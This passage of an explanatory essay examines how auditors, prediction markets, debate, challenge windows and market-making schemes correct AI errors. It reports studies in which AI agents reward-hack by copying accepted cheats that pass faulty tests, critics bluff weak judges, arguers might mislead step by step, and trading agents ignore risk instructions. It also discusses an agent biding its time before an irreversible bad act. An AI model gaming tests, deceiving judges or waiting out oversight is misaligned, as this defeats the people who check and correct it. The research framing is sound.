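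Secrecy may carry over to auditing too, because an auditor who explains a method for finding a whole class of faults may lose future work to the developer or to other auditors. Reporting one faulty function gives away little.

### Traders and debaters

A trader who buys a fully paid contract in a prediction market can lose only its price, so they never face a margin call. They can also bet that there is no fault without borrowing, by buying the opposite contract. But they still need money to buy the contracts. Traders who have to sell before resolution also face noise-trader risk, and those who trade with other people's money can have it withdrawn after a run of losses.

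A debater in training has no capital. The table compares it with an auditor, based on how debate and auditing work rather than on measurements of either.

| Cost to an arbitrageur | Auditor with a budget | Debater in training |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A few refused warnings can damage its reputation | Training usually aims at average reward, so a variable reward is not a cost in itself |
| Short selling | Someone must give it access to the system and a way to report faults | The rules give every claim an opponent |
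| Margin | It may have to pay for a search before it earns anything | The developer pays for the computation |
| Equity capital | The funder can withdraw | It has no backers and starts the next debate on the same terms |

A debater can't go bankrupt, so a run of bad luck won't force it out of a debate it would eventually have won. But losses still change its behavior. If a judge keeps rejecting sound objections, training will teach the critic to stop raising them. Kenton and colleagues measured something similar when they weakened their judge and the critic began relying on bluffs. Unreliable rulings caused that failure, and giving the critic more resources would not have fixed it.

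The limit on capital applies to the developer instead. In the earlier example from Li and colleagues' protocol, the developer needed 293 debates to be 99% sure of catching one false claim. A developer who pays for that many debates on every software change, and sees nearly all the changes pass, may decide to run fewer.

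## Deadlines: corrections that pay or arrive too late

A corrector with enough money and a competent judge can still fail because of timing. If the truth comes out years from now, the reward may be less than the corrector's money could have earned elsewhere in the meantime. If the decision is made before the correction arrives, the corrector may collect the full reward for a correction that changed nothing.

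### The price of waiting for the truth

Suppose a prediction market offers contracts that resolve in three years on an event that cannot happen. A "no" contract will certainly pay 1, but 0.89 in a savings account at 4% a year will also grow to about 1 in that time, so nobody gains by paying more than about 0.89 for the contract. A "yes" and a "no" together cost 1, so "yes" can trade at 0.11, which implies an 11% chance of an impossible event. The interest that a "no" buyer gives up is the carrying cost of the position.

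The longer the wait and the better the alternatives, the larger the error that nobody has a reason to correct.

| Time to resolution | Highest lasting price for an impossible event if money earns 4% elsewhere | The same if money earns 10% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| 1 year | 3.8% | 9.1% |
| 3 years | 11.1% | 24.9% |
| 10 years | 32.4% | 61.4% |

Carrying cost discourages bets on one side more than the other. Suppose an event three years away has a true chance of 20%, and traders care only about average returns. At a carrying cost of 4% a year, they will buy "yes" only below 0.18 and "no" only when "yes" costs more than 0.29. The price can therefore be as much as two points too low or nine points too high without giving them a reason to trade. The pattern reverses for likely events, so long waits tend to leave prices too close to 50%.

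In a market on AI faults, having to lock up money until the market resolves discourages traders from correcting false alarms more than missed faults. A trader who finds a serious fault that the market considers unlikely can buy "yes" at 0.05 and give up less than a cent of interest over three years. A trader who knows that the system is sound must tie up 0.95 to gain 0.05. A price of 8% could therefore mean that informed people doubt the system is sound, or only that nobody wants to lock up money to bet against a fault.

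In 2025, Polymarket, an exchange where people bet with cryptocurrency, ran a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. "Yes" traded at around 3%. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year?* attributes this price to the value of having cash available. In an example from the discussion below the post, someone buys "no" for 97 cents, then sells it for 95 cents to fund a much better bet on the New York mayoral election in November. The person on the other side bought "yes" for 3 cents and sells it for 5, making a profit without believing that Jesus will return.

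Other commenters suspected that the 3% reflected jokes, payments that Polymarket makes to people who post offers on both sides, or the risk of a wrong ruling, so it doesn't cleanly measure carrying cost. The price of the 2026 contract doesn't either, because traders pushed it up to win a side bet on the odds, Gizmodo reported. The post's other example has fewer rival explanations. In June 2024, Polymarket's odds implied that the Democrats had a 6.5% chance of winning Kentucky, when the real chance was about 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of 16% a year to keep their money free.

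### Are long-dated prices less accurate?

Page and Clemen studied more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. Maresca (2026) reports in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* that they found prices were reasonably accurate close to resolution, but 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points too close to 50% in markets with more than 100 days left.

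In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) found a similar drift in 353 million trades on Polymarket and its rival Kalshi. Le measures it with a slope that equals 1 when prices match how often events happen and exceeds 1 when prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the slope averaged 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 when the close was more than a month away. At a slope of 1.32, events priced at 10% happen about 5% of the time if prices have no other bias.

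Carrying cost can't explain all of this. Political contracts on Kalshi had a slope of 1.34 even in their final hour, when the forgone interest is almost nothing. Entertainment contracts showed no such bias more than a month out, with a slope of 0.96. Le's longest category also groups together all contracts more than a month out, so it is weak evidence about contracts lasting several years.

Both exchanges now pay interest on some open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. Polymarket pays 4% a year to "keep long-term pricing accurate", but only in selected markets. In March 2026 it listed thirteen, all about elections, national leaders or the war in Ukraine.

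Interest at 4% removes the carrying cost for a trader whose alternative is a savings account. A trader who expects 10% from shares would still pay only about $0.85 for the three-year "no" contract, up from $0.75 without interest. The exchange pays interest on a position's current value, so a trader who buys 1,000 contracts at $0.50 earns interest on $250 if the price halves.

Too few long contracts have resolved under these policies to show whether the policies work, so Maresca simulated them. In each of 400 sessions, ten traders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received private hints about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. They could bet on the event or keep their cash for safe and risky investments. The bets resolved after either four days or two years, and positions earned interest in some sessions but not in others.

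Without interest, the final price missed the true probability by an average of 2.0 percentage points in the four-day markets and 2.8 in the two-year ones. The gap between the price and the traders' own estimates grew by almost the same amount, so the traders had more accurate estimates than the price but chose not to trade on them. The share of their wealth in the market fell from 75% in the four-day markets to 17% in the two-year ones. Interest raised that share to 62% and removed about 83% of the extra error.

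An extra error of 0.7 points is far below the 6 points that Maresca's version of the theory predicted. Maresca suggests that earlier studies mistook real uncertainty about distant events for carrying cost. But the simulated traders had just ten rounds, and no better bet appeared halfway through to make them want to sell, as one did in the mayoral example. Maresca had also dropped the most cautious traders, who rarely took part in trial runs.

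*Issues with Futarchy*, a critique of government by prediction market, points out that a 10% pricing error is worth correcting if the market resolves in a year but not if it takes twenty, because the gain is then only about 0.5% a year. It also notes that nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. No interest rate would therefore give traders much reason to correct a price that understates the risk of an AI catastrophe.

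### Waiting for the other traders

A trader need not hold a contract until it resolves. The trader can sell at a profit once enough other people have acted on the error to move the price, so the wait depends on when they act. Abreu and Brunnermeier (2002), in *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage*, proved that this dependence can keep a price wrong even after every informed trader has noticed the error.

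In their model, a price departs from the true value at an unknown moment, and traders learn of it one after another without knowing how many learned earlier. Less informed traders take the other side of the first bets against the error, so the price corrects only when enough informed traders have bet. Holding any open position costs money.

In a market of 100 traders, one learns of the error each day. At the start, 30 traders must bet to correct the price. That number falls steadily until day 300, when the price would correct by itself. A trader with an open position on the day of the correction gains 10, and a position costs 0.50 a day. So holding one is worthwhile only when the chance of a correction that day is at least 5%.

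A trader who has just learned of the error knows only that it began within the last 100 days. If all the traders reason alike, the chance of a correction on any given day starts at about 1% and rises as the days pass without one. It reaches 5% after 80 days, so everyone waits that long before betting. The price corrects on day 100, when all 100 traders know of the error but only 20 have bet. If each had bet as soon as they learned of it, the price would have corrected around day 27.

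With a holding cost of 0.60 a day, the error lasts about 133 days, and everybody knows about it for the last 33. If the gain were 20 instead of 10, nobody would wait, so small errors can outlast large ones.

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) applies the same reasoning to a price that keeps rising. Traders who know the price is too high make money by staying in, and those who sell just before the crash make the most. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum Fund, knew that technology stocks were overvalued but held on to them. He later explained: "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth." Franzoni notes that investors poured money into Quantum while it was riding the boom and left Tiger, which had refused to do so.

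In this model, a minor news event can set off a crash because it gives everyone the same moment to act. *Out of Sync*, a study of short sellers, also found evidence of the delay in real markets. When short sellers opened their positions at more scattered times, stocks were more overpriced and took longer to correct, even if they were cheap to short.

### When auditors wait for each other

A bounty hunter with a reproducible bug doesn't face this problem. One report is enough for the company to confirm the fault, and if only the first finder gets paid, a hunter who waits may lose the payment to someone else. Competition then speeds up the correction.

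Auditors can face this problem when a developer acts only on several independent objections. Suppose ten auditors have each noticed that a safety test is unreliable, and the developer will halt the release if at least three object. With the reward and loss from the earlier example, an auditor will object only if the chance of success is at least one in three. An auditor who expects each of the other nine to object with probability 0.2, independently, has a 56% chance of being joined by at least two of them, and so objects. If that probability is 0.1, the chance falls to 23% and the auditor keeps quiet. If all ten auditors expect the others to keep quiet, none of them will object.

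The developer could ask all the auditors to submit sealed opinions on the same day, so that nobody has to go first. This would remove the uncertainty about timing but not the loss from being outvoted, so the developer would also have to stop penalising auditors for objecting alone. Otherwise, auditors would have an incentive to look where they expect others to look. Abreu and Brunnermeier describe the same incentive among traders, who gain nothing from researching important information that everyone else ignores.

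### Challenge windows

When a decision cannot wait for a full check, a scheme can still allow some time for objections. Systems for outsourced computation do this with a challenge window. A company might pay a contractor to run a large computation. Running it again to check the answer would double the cost, so the contractor posts a deposit with its answer. The answer becomes final unless someone disputes it within a set period. Some networks that process transactions for the Ethereum blockchain have used a window of about a week. In a dispute, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, much as debaters do. The judge runs that step, and the loser forfeits its deposit.

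A longer window gives correctors more time but delays every sound result. The table assumes that correctors have the same chance of finding a given fault each day until they find it.

| Challenge window | Faults found in time if the search takes 2 days on average | Faults found in time if it takes 6 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39% | 15% |
| 3 days | 78% | 39% |
| 7 days | 97% | 69% |
| 14 days | 99.9% | 90% |

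Suppose a company applies such a window to its software changes. One change in ten is faulty, a fault that gets through costs $200,000, and each day of delay costs $1,000 per change. If a search takes two days on average, the company should stop waiting after about 4.6 days, because each further day would cost more than it is expected to save. If a fault cost $2 million instead, the best window would be twice as long.

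If AI triples the number of changes and the number of correctors stays the same, the average search might take six days instead of two. The best window for the $200,000 fault then grows to about 7.2 days, and correctors still miss 30% of these faults.

The window must also leave time for the dispute, and a bad-faith party can use that time to stall. Narrowing a million steps to one takes about twenty rounds. If each side may take a day for each move, a party that always takes the full day adds twenty days. Giving each side a total time allowance, like a chess clock, prevents this, so that with three days each, the dispute ends within six days.

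A rival who wants to hold up a sound result can start a new dispute under another name when the last one ends. If each dispute costs a $5,000 deposit and delays the result by three days, ten disputes delay it by a month for $50,000. Hearing all ten at once limits the delay but forces the honest side to answer them simultaneously. Raising the deposit to $20,000 makes the delay four times as expensive, but it also deters honest correctors. If the reward is $10,000, they need a two-thirds chance of success to break even, up from one third.

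Whoever submits a false result stalls in the opposite way, by using up the correction period before anyone objects. They could submit hundreds of results just before a holiday, or publish an answer and withhold the data needed to check it. The correction period should therefore start only when correctors have everything they need, and it should lengthen as the queue of results to check grows.

### Letting errors through and training against them

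Buhl and colleagues accept that some corrections will come too late. Their safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The developer keeps using debate to judge the agent's actions during deployment and regularly retrains the agent on the results. A bad action may take effect before it is caught, but the retraining should make the next one less likely.

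Correcting errors by retraining is enough only in a "low-stakes" setting, where a few bad decisions can do little damage. The most harm one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions between retrainings, must be small compared with everything at stake. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss compared with an aligned system then grows at most with the square root of the number of decisions. Four times as many decisions double the limit on the total loss, so the limit on the average loss per decision halves. Retraining half as often also doubles the limit on the total loss.

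In one example, an agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps twelve hours, doing research that would take people one or two weeks. It sends out a paper, and the developer resets the datacentre. Because the paper can do more harm than a single step of the work, it is checked before anyone uses it. A separately trained version of the model debates the paper several times, and the developer discards the paper if it fails any of these debates.

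The rest of the argument depends on how many bad actions it takes to cause serious harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad. Sabotage that requires twenty bad actions then has about a 0.3% chance of succeeding in one run, while sabotage that requires only one is almost certain to succeed.

Buhl and colleagues therefore exclude settings where a single error can be disastrous. Retraining cannot undo an irreversible action, and an agent that behaved well in training might be waiting for a chance to take one. They suggest judging many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but say this would only partly solve the problem. Someone deciding whether to install new software in a hospital would still need the correction before installing it.

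### When other agents have already seen the error

Even a prompt correction can come too late if other AI systems have already seen the error. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected.

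Agents with only honest work in the record cheated 4% of the time, but 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Fewer agents copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected, though most still did. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats still cheated. The reviewer was nearly perfect by the usual measure of a judge, but its rulings didn't remove the working example from the record.

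Reversing a mistaken acceptance also had a limited effect. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included an audit that had overturned the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

Warnings worked much better when they came early. After an honest agent sent a message about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was not yet labelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was recorded as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, a single planted cheater led 30% of the others to cheat within a few rounds. Warnings from honest agents kept this to 12%.

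These tasks made cheating unusually tempting, because honest work could never pass. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. How far cheating spread also varied by task. On the second problem Vaid gave the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Where copying does occur, it weakens the case for calling a setting low-stakes, because the 0.3% chance of sabotage was calculated by assuming that bad actions happen independently. If many agents share a record during a twelve-hour run, one bad action can lead to dozens before the next retraining. Resetting the datacentre would clear the record, but only after the run. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before then. No one has tested whether deleting rejected cheats from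 the record would stop the copying.

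## Markets that price AI answers

A trader who wants to bet that the faulty software change will fail needs someone to take the other side. Few people have an opinion about one function in one company's code, so an ordinary exchange might have no trades. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* proposed market scoring rules for such thin markets. A sponsor funds an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at some price.

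### What the sponsor pays for a correction

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *q* ends up, at resolution, with

*b* ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens, and *b* ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't.

The sponsor chooses *b*, the market's liquidity. The larger *b* is, the more contracts a trader must buy to move the price by a given amount.

Suppose *b* is 100, the price is 0.5, and a trader learns that the true chance is 0.9. Buying about 220 contracts for 161 moves the price to 0.9. The trader gains 58.8 if the event happens and loses 160.9 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 36.8. Stopping short of 0.9 or going past it would lower that average, so under this rule traders have an incentive to move the price to the probability they believe is right.

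The average gain also limits how much research the market will pay for. Suppose the price is 0.5 and an investigation is equally likely to show that the true chance is 0.9 or 0.1. Either result would earn a trader 36.8 on average, so a trader who cares about average gains won't spend 40 on the investigation, even if the answer would save the company millions. Correcting smaller errors earns much less. Moving the price from 0.5 to a correct 0.6 earns 2.0 on average, and if a rival has already moved it from 0.5 to 0.8, moving it to a correct 0.9 earns 3.7.

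A sponsor can buy more research by raising *b*, but this also raises its maximum loss, which is *b* ln 2 if the price starts at 0.5.

| Liquidity (*b*) | Average reward for correcting 0.5 to 0.9 | Most the sponsor can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.8 | 69.3 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 693 |
| 10,000 | 3,681 | 6,931 |

The sponsor's maximum loss doesn't depend on how many people trade, because the sponsor pays only for the overall movement from the opening price to the final one. Hanson (2007) says in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that a group of traders costs the sponsor no more than a single trader.

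If one software change in ten is faulty, the market should open at 0.10. With *b* at 100, a trader whose check reveals for certain whether the change is faulty earns about 32.5 on average. To pay for a check that costs 1,700, the sponsor would have to raise *b* to about 5,200, and could then lose about 12,000 on a single change. The sponsor would lose 1,700 on average, the same as it would cost to hire the checker directly. The market is useful when the sponsor doesn't know who can do the check.

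The post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* recommends setting the subsidy parameter, *b*, according to how important the question is, and perhaps lowering it once key information becomes public. It also points out that one sponsor pays for information that everyone can then use. If ten companies rely on the same AI model, each has a reason to wait for another to fund the market.

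### A market in what a human will conclude

The scoring rule needs an outcome to pay out on, and many AI answers never get one. Nobody may ever learn whether a rejected research plan would have worked. Hubinger's proposal in *AI safety via market making* replaces the outcome with a human's final opinion. It trains two models, a predictor and an arguer. For a yes-or-no question, a training round works like this:

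1. The predictor gives the probability that the human will end up answering yes.
2. The arguer writes something intended to move the human as far as possible from that prediction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and predicts again. The arguer's reward grows with the distance between the two predictions.
4. The two models repeat this until the predictions stop changing. The human then gives an opinion based on all the arguments, and the training process scores every prediction against it.

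Suppose the question is whether the software change works, and the predictor starts with a probability of 0.9 that it does. The arguer points out that production runs a different version of the library, and the prediction falls to 0.1. If no further argument from the arguer would change the prediction, the human's opinion settles near 0.1, and the predictor loses reward for having started at 0.9. With enough training, the predictor should give 0.1 before the arguer says anything. The developer then uses the predictor without the arguer.

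The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event being traded. If contracts cost $0.50 each, such a trader could buy 20 for $10, then raise the event's probability to 0.9, making the contracts worth $18. A price that stays at $0.50 despite such traders must already reflect everything they could do. In the proposal, the trader's actions are the arguments and the event is the human's opinion.

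The arguer must optimize only its reward for the current step, a property Hubinger calls myopia. An arguer that planned ahead could move the prediction from 0.1 to 0.4 with a misleading fact, then back to 0.2 by explaining it. It would be rewarded for a total movement of 0.5, whereas giving the full explanation at once would move the prediction by only 0.1. Hubinger proposed using the predictor to help check that both models were myopic, but had not tested this.

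### Arguments that are too long or too hard to find

The predictions may stop changing because no argument would change the human's mind, or because one would but the arguer can't find it or fit it into the exchange. The proposal doesn't distinguish between these cases or account for the effort of the arguer's search. If the arguer knows that an answer is wrong but can't locate the flaw, as with an obfuscated argument, the predictor learns to forecast the opinion of a human who never hears about the flaw.

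A commenter on the post showed how quickly length becomes a problem. Suppose a human who can add only two numbers at a time wants the sum of 1,024 numbers. A debate can settle this in about ten rounds by halving the list each round, as in the earlier example of counting primes. In market making, the human has no reason to trust the arguer's total for half the list, so the arguer must show about a thousand additions. The commenter compared market making to NP, the class of problems whose solutions have a short proof that the judge can check in full. Debate corresponds to PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger.

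Hubinger replied that the arguer could quote the predictor's own answers for each half of the list. If the predictor is always right about shorter lists, the human only has to add two totals. The commenter objected that most questions don't break down so neatly into smaller ones. The predictor's wrong answers could then support each other, as when "8 − 5 is 2" is used to justify "2 + 5 is 8" and vice versa.

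In another of the commenter's examples, the human can inspect coins only one at a time. The human estimates the number of heads by counting those seen so far and assuming that half of the remaining coins are heads. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins are heads and the exchange is limited to twenty arguments, each revealing one coin. The final estimate will be between 490 and 510, whichever coins the arguer reveals. A predictor that forecasts this estimate perfectly will still miss the true number of heads by at least 90.

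Hubinger intended to train only on questions where the predictions settled. Another commenter asked what would happen with questions that take longer to settle, such as asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger said this depended on how neural networks generalise, which nobody understood well enough to give an answer. A settled opinion can also be wrong, for example if an early argument persuades the human to stop reading.

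Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested the exchange on 16 language models. The same model played both roles, and its own opinion replaced the human's. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and final answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

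Models in the Qwen family gained an average of 6 to 10 percentage points, depending on the question set. Gains for the GPT and Llama families were mostly small, and two of the five GPT-family models got worse on four of the five sets. Market making was up to 8 points more accurate than debate, though debate sometimes improved more on its starting point. These results show that some models revise their answers usefully when challenged, but they provide little evidence about whether the full proposal works, because the study assumed good faith on both sides and the predictor had no human's opinion to forecast. The stopping rule was also loose, since it counted predictions of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.65 as settled even though they cross from no to yes.

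### When leaving out the context pays

The arguer in Hubinger's scheme earns more for a misleading fact than for the full story if nobody rebuts it. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) studies the same problem in a market where sellers offer facts to a buyer making a decision. The buyer can't tell what a fact is worth without seeing it, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. An earlier design, the Information Bazaar, has a language model inspect each fact and decide for the buyer whether to purchase it.

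Inspection doesn't help if the fact is misleading by itself. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a software change is faulty. A seller knows that the same AI system's last change was followed by a crash, which would raise the buyer's estimate to 0.4. The seller also knows that a failing disk probably caused the crash, which would lower the estimate to 0.2.

Suppose the buyer values information by the logarithmic rule with *b* at 100. A buyer who hears only about the crash raises their estimate from 0.1 to 0.4 and values the news at 31.1. A buyer who hears about both the crash and the disk raises it only to 0.2, the right figure, and values the two facts together at 4.4. A seller paid on the buyer's immediate valuation therefore earns about seven times as much by not mentioning the disk. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh's own comparison covers only the case where the event happens,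 but it also favours the seller who leaves out the context. Someone who knew both facts would value the news of the crash alone at −4.7, because it replaces an estimate of 0.1 with a worse one.

Their remedy, recursive inspection, treats the purchase as a decision that the buyer may need information to make. Before paying for the news of the crash, the inspecting model queries the market for information relevant to that purchase. Another seller can then offer the fact about the disk, a further model inspects that offer, and so on to a fixed depth. The purchases start at the deepest level, and each model passes what it bought to the levels above.

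Passing everything on matters because a fact bought to assess another fact may also change the original decision. In one example, a buyer learns that rice is unhealthy and that legumes are toxic, then buys the fact that boiling removes the toxins. If this last fact only helps to choose which warnings to buy, the buyer still won't know that boiled legumes are a safe meal.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what sellers will offer can expect to do at least as well with recursive inspection as with any other protocol that makes buyers pay for the information they use. But the method suits sellers who already have the information and can retrieve it with little effort, which makes it a poor fit for AI training, where a model may have to do a lot of work to produce the information.

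For training, they propose a different scheme that extends market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. Copies of one model take turns adding information until none expects to gain by adding more. The human then looks at everything and rewards each copy for how much its contribution improved the decision. In the software example, the copy that reported only the crash would get a reward of −4.7, and the copy that explained it would get 9.2.

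This scheme fails when defending a correct answer costs more than it gains. Suppose a reviewing system could correctly warn that a function returns the wrong value, and holding the release would be worth 1 more than shipping it. A reply that costs little to produce and cites the library's documentation would make the warning look mistaken. Refuting that reply would require a test that costs 100, which no copy will run to gain 1. The first copy predicts this and doesn't give the warning, so the company ships the faulty change.

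If the right decision were worth 10,000 more, running the test would be profitable. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore hope to prove that the loss from a wrong decision can't exceed some measure of the "cost of defense", but haven't yet. Even this limit would offer little protection against obfuscated arguments, because the dishonest side can use them to make the defence as expensive as it likes.

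### Traders who each know part of the answer

Sometimes no single trader knows enough to see the error. One trader may know which library version production runs, and another may know how that version behaves. Each can learn from the other's trades, but only by working out what the other must have known.

Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language models can combine their information by trading in a market. Three AI traders took turns in a market with the logarithmic rule and *b* set to 100. They traded on whether a company's profits would exceed a target, which depended on whether sales had been high in each of three countries. The traders' combined information was always enough to determine the answer. Galanis ran 4,076 of these markets at four levels of difficulty.

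At the easiest level, the answer was yes if sales were high in at least two countries. Each trader knew about sales in one country. A trader who knows that sales were high in the first country should move the price to 0.75. The next trader can infer from that price that sales were high there and, knowing that they were also high in the second country, move the price to 1.

At the hardest level, the answer was yes only if sales were high in exactly two of three countries, and each of the three traders saw the results for a different pair. Sales were high in all three. Trader 1 sees two high results and leaves the price at 0.5, from which the others can infer that trader 1 has seen at least one. Trader 2 also sees two high results and leaves the price at 0.5. Trader 3 can then reason that if sales had been low in the country trader 3 can't see, trader 2 would have known that exactly two were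 high and moved the price to 1. Sales must therefore be high in all three countries, and trader 3 should move the price to 0.

In markets run with models available in January 2026, the median final price of the correct answer was close to 1 at the two easiest difficulty levels, 0.73 at the next and 0.5 at the hardest. Traders lost an average of £46 each, while perfect reasoning would have earned them about £25. Allowing public comments, running markets for longer and providing summaries of earlier markets made no measurable difference to accuracy.

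Galanis repeated the experiment in April with the strongest models then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models did better at the three easier levels and got every market right at the second. But at the hardest level, only 17% of markets ended near the correct price, down from 19%. The share that were confidently wrong fell from 30% to 10%, while the share that ended near 0.5 rose from 38% to 66%. An uncertain price is better for a decision-maker than a confidently wrong one, but the uncertain prices still didn't reflect the answer that the traders had between them. Reasoning at this depth is also hard for people, most of whom manage about two steps in similar experiments.

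### Ten traders with the same blind spot

Adding AI traders improves a market only if the traders make different mistakes. Suppose a sponsor uses ten traders, and each misses 30% of faults. If their errors are independent, all ten will miss a given fault about six times in a million. If they all miss the same faults, the ten will catch no more than one would.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured how close AI traders come to this extreme. They gave ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, $100 each to trade on questions based on common misconceptions. The market used the logarithmic rule with *b* set to 100, and each question had two possible answers and three rounds of trading.

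The average correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters with the formula *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*), where *N* is the number of traders and *r* is the correlation. Ten traders are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to hardly more, because the result cannot exceed 1/*r*.

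The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy answering alone, a difference within the margin of error. Its accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% with five to forty traders.

In a simple model, ten traders share the same verdict on 70% of changes and judge the rest independently, which gives a correlation of 0.70. If each trader misses 30% of faults, all ten together still miss 21%. Lowering the correlation to 0.40 reduces this to 12%.

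Raising *b* has little effect on a shared blind spot, because none of the traders knows there is a reward to collect. But it would increase the reward for an outsider who makes different mistakes. If *b* is 100 and the copies have pushed the price of the correct answer down to 0.05, a trader who correctly puts its probability at 0.9 expects to gain 238, more than six times the reward for correcting a price of 0.5.

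Mixing model families is one way to bring in such outsiders. In a comparison of four families, errors by models from different families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten traders with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Assigning ten copies of Llama different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Sampling their answers more randomly lowered it by about as much but appeared to reduce accuracy.

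Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the responses people prefer. In two versions of the open model Tulu 3, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 and from 0.47 to 0.75. It also raised the larger version's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so a sponsor wouldn't necessarily do better with models trained without it. The questions may exaggerate the problem, since they target misconceptions that models tend to share because of their training data. The traders were also overconfident and followed a fixed betting rule, and the study didn't test models with more than 70 billion parameters.

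### Turning a forecast into a trade

A trader must also decide how much to bet. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, took the forecasts an AI agent had made while trading on Polymarket and replayed them under five betting rules, with the same markets and prices each time.

| Betting rule | Trades | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast that showed an expected profit | 58 | −10.7% |
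| Same trades, with larger stakes where forecast and price differed more | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on forecasts more than five points above the price | 48 | −9.3% |
| $10 on trades that passed checks on data, confidence and risk | 42 | −4.7% |
| Same 42 trades, with stakes based on the size of the expected gain and limits on risk | 42 | +15.9% |

Betting more on larger disagreements did so badly because the agent was often wrong when it disagreed most with the market. Its forecasts were poor overall, with an average squared error of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

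The rule that made money used a cautious version of the Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run if the forecast is right. In one case, the agent put the chance that oil would stay below $100 at 82%, while the market price implied 34.6%. Under the full formula, the agent would have staked 72.5% of its money, but under the rule it staked a quarter of that.

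The 95% confidence interval for this rule's return runs from 3.8% to 30.0%, but it is based on only 42 trades, some of which the researchers valued at current prices because the markets hadn't resolved. The same trades lost money with equal stakes, so the profit depended on which trades happened to get the larger stakes.

Wang and colleagues also describe a live test called Prediction Arena, in which six leading models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days. Each model lost between 16% and 31% of its money. The models often ignored instructions in their prompts about managing risk, and only the limits built into the trading software held.

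## Opponents who pay to keep an error in place

A manipulator pushes prices the wrong way on purpose, whereas noise traders do it by mistake. The manipulator accepts losing money on the trades because the wrong price leads to a decision that is worth more to them than those losses.

Suppose the company will ship the software change only if the market price, which estimates the chance of a fault, is below 0.10. The vendor of the coding system earns 10,000 if the change ships. A trader has examined the change and correctly puts the chance of a fault at 0.9. Under the logarithmic scoring rule with *b* at 100, pushing the price from 0.9 down to 0.05 costs the vendor 238 on average, and the trader gains 238 on average by pushing it back up. The vendor can afford to do this 42 times. Each correction requires another 225 from the trader, who loses it if nobody confirms the fault. After ten rounds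 the trader has 2,250 at risk. If the trader runs out of money before the vendor does, the price stays at 0.05 and the change ships.

### Letting prices decide

In a decision market, prices guide or determine the choice. Hanson described the idea in 1999 and, as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, soon called its use in government "futarchy". For the software change, the company could open two markets on next quarter's customer satisfaction score. Bets in one would count only if the company ships the change, and bets in the other only if it holds the change back. The company would choose the option with the higher predicted score, refund all bets in the other market, and pay out the remaining bets once it knew the score.

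The author of a bad proposal gains whatever the proposal grants them, while a corrector gains only the profit from the trade, and only if the trade isn't refunded. If correctors sell enough "ship" contracts to stop the release, the company refunds those trades and the correctors earn nothing from them. They profit from selling the overpriced contracts only if the release goes ahead.

### Defending the price of a bad proposal

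Some cryptocurrency projects make decisions this way and measure success by the price of their own token. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) describes several ways to exploit such a system. For each proposal, people trade a "pass" version of the token, which counts only if the proposal passes, and a "fail" version, which counts only if it doesn't. In the essay's examples, a proposal passes if the pass token trades at least 2% above the fail token.

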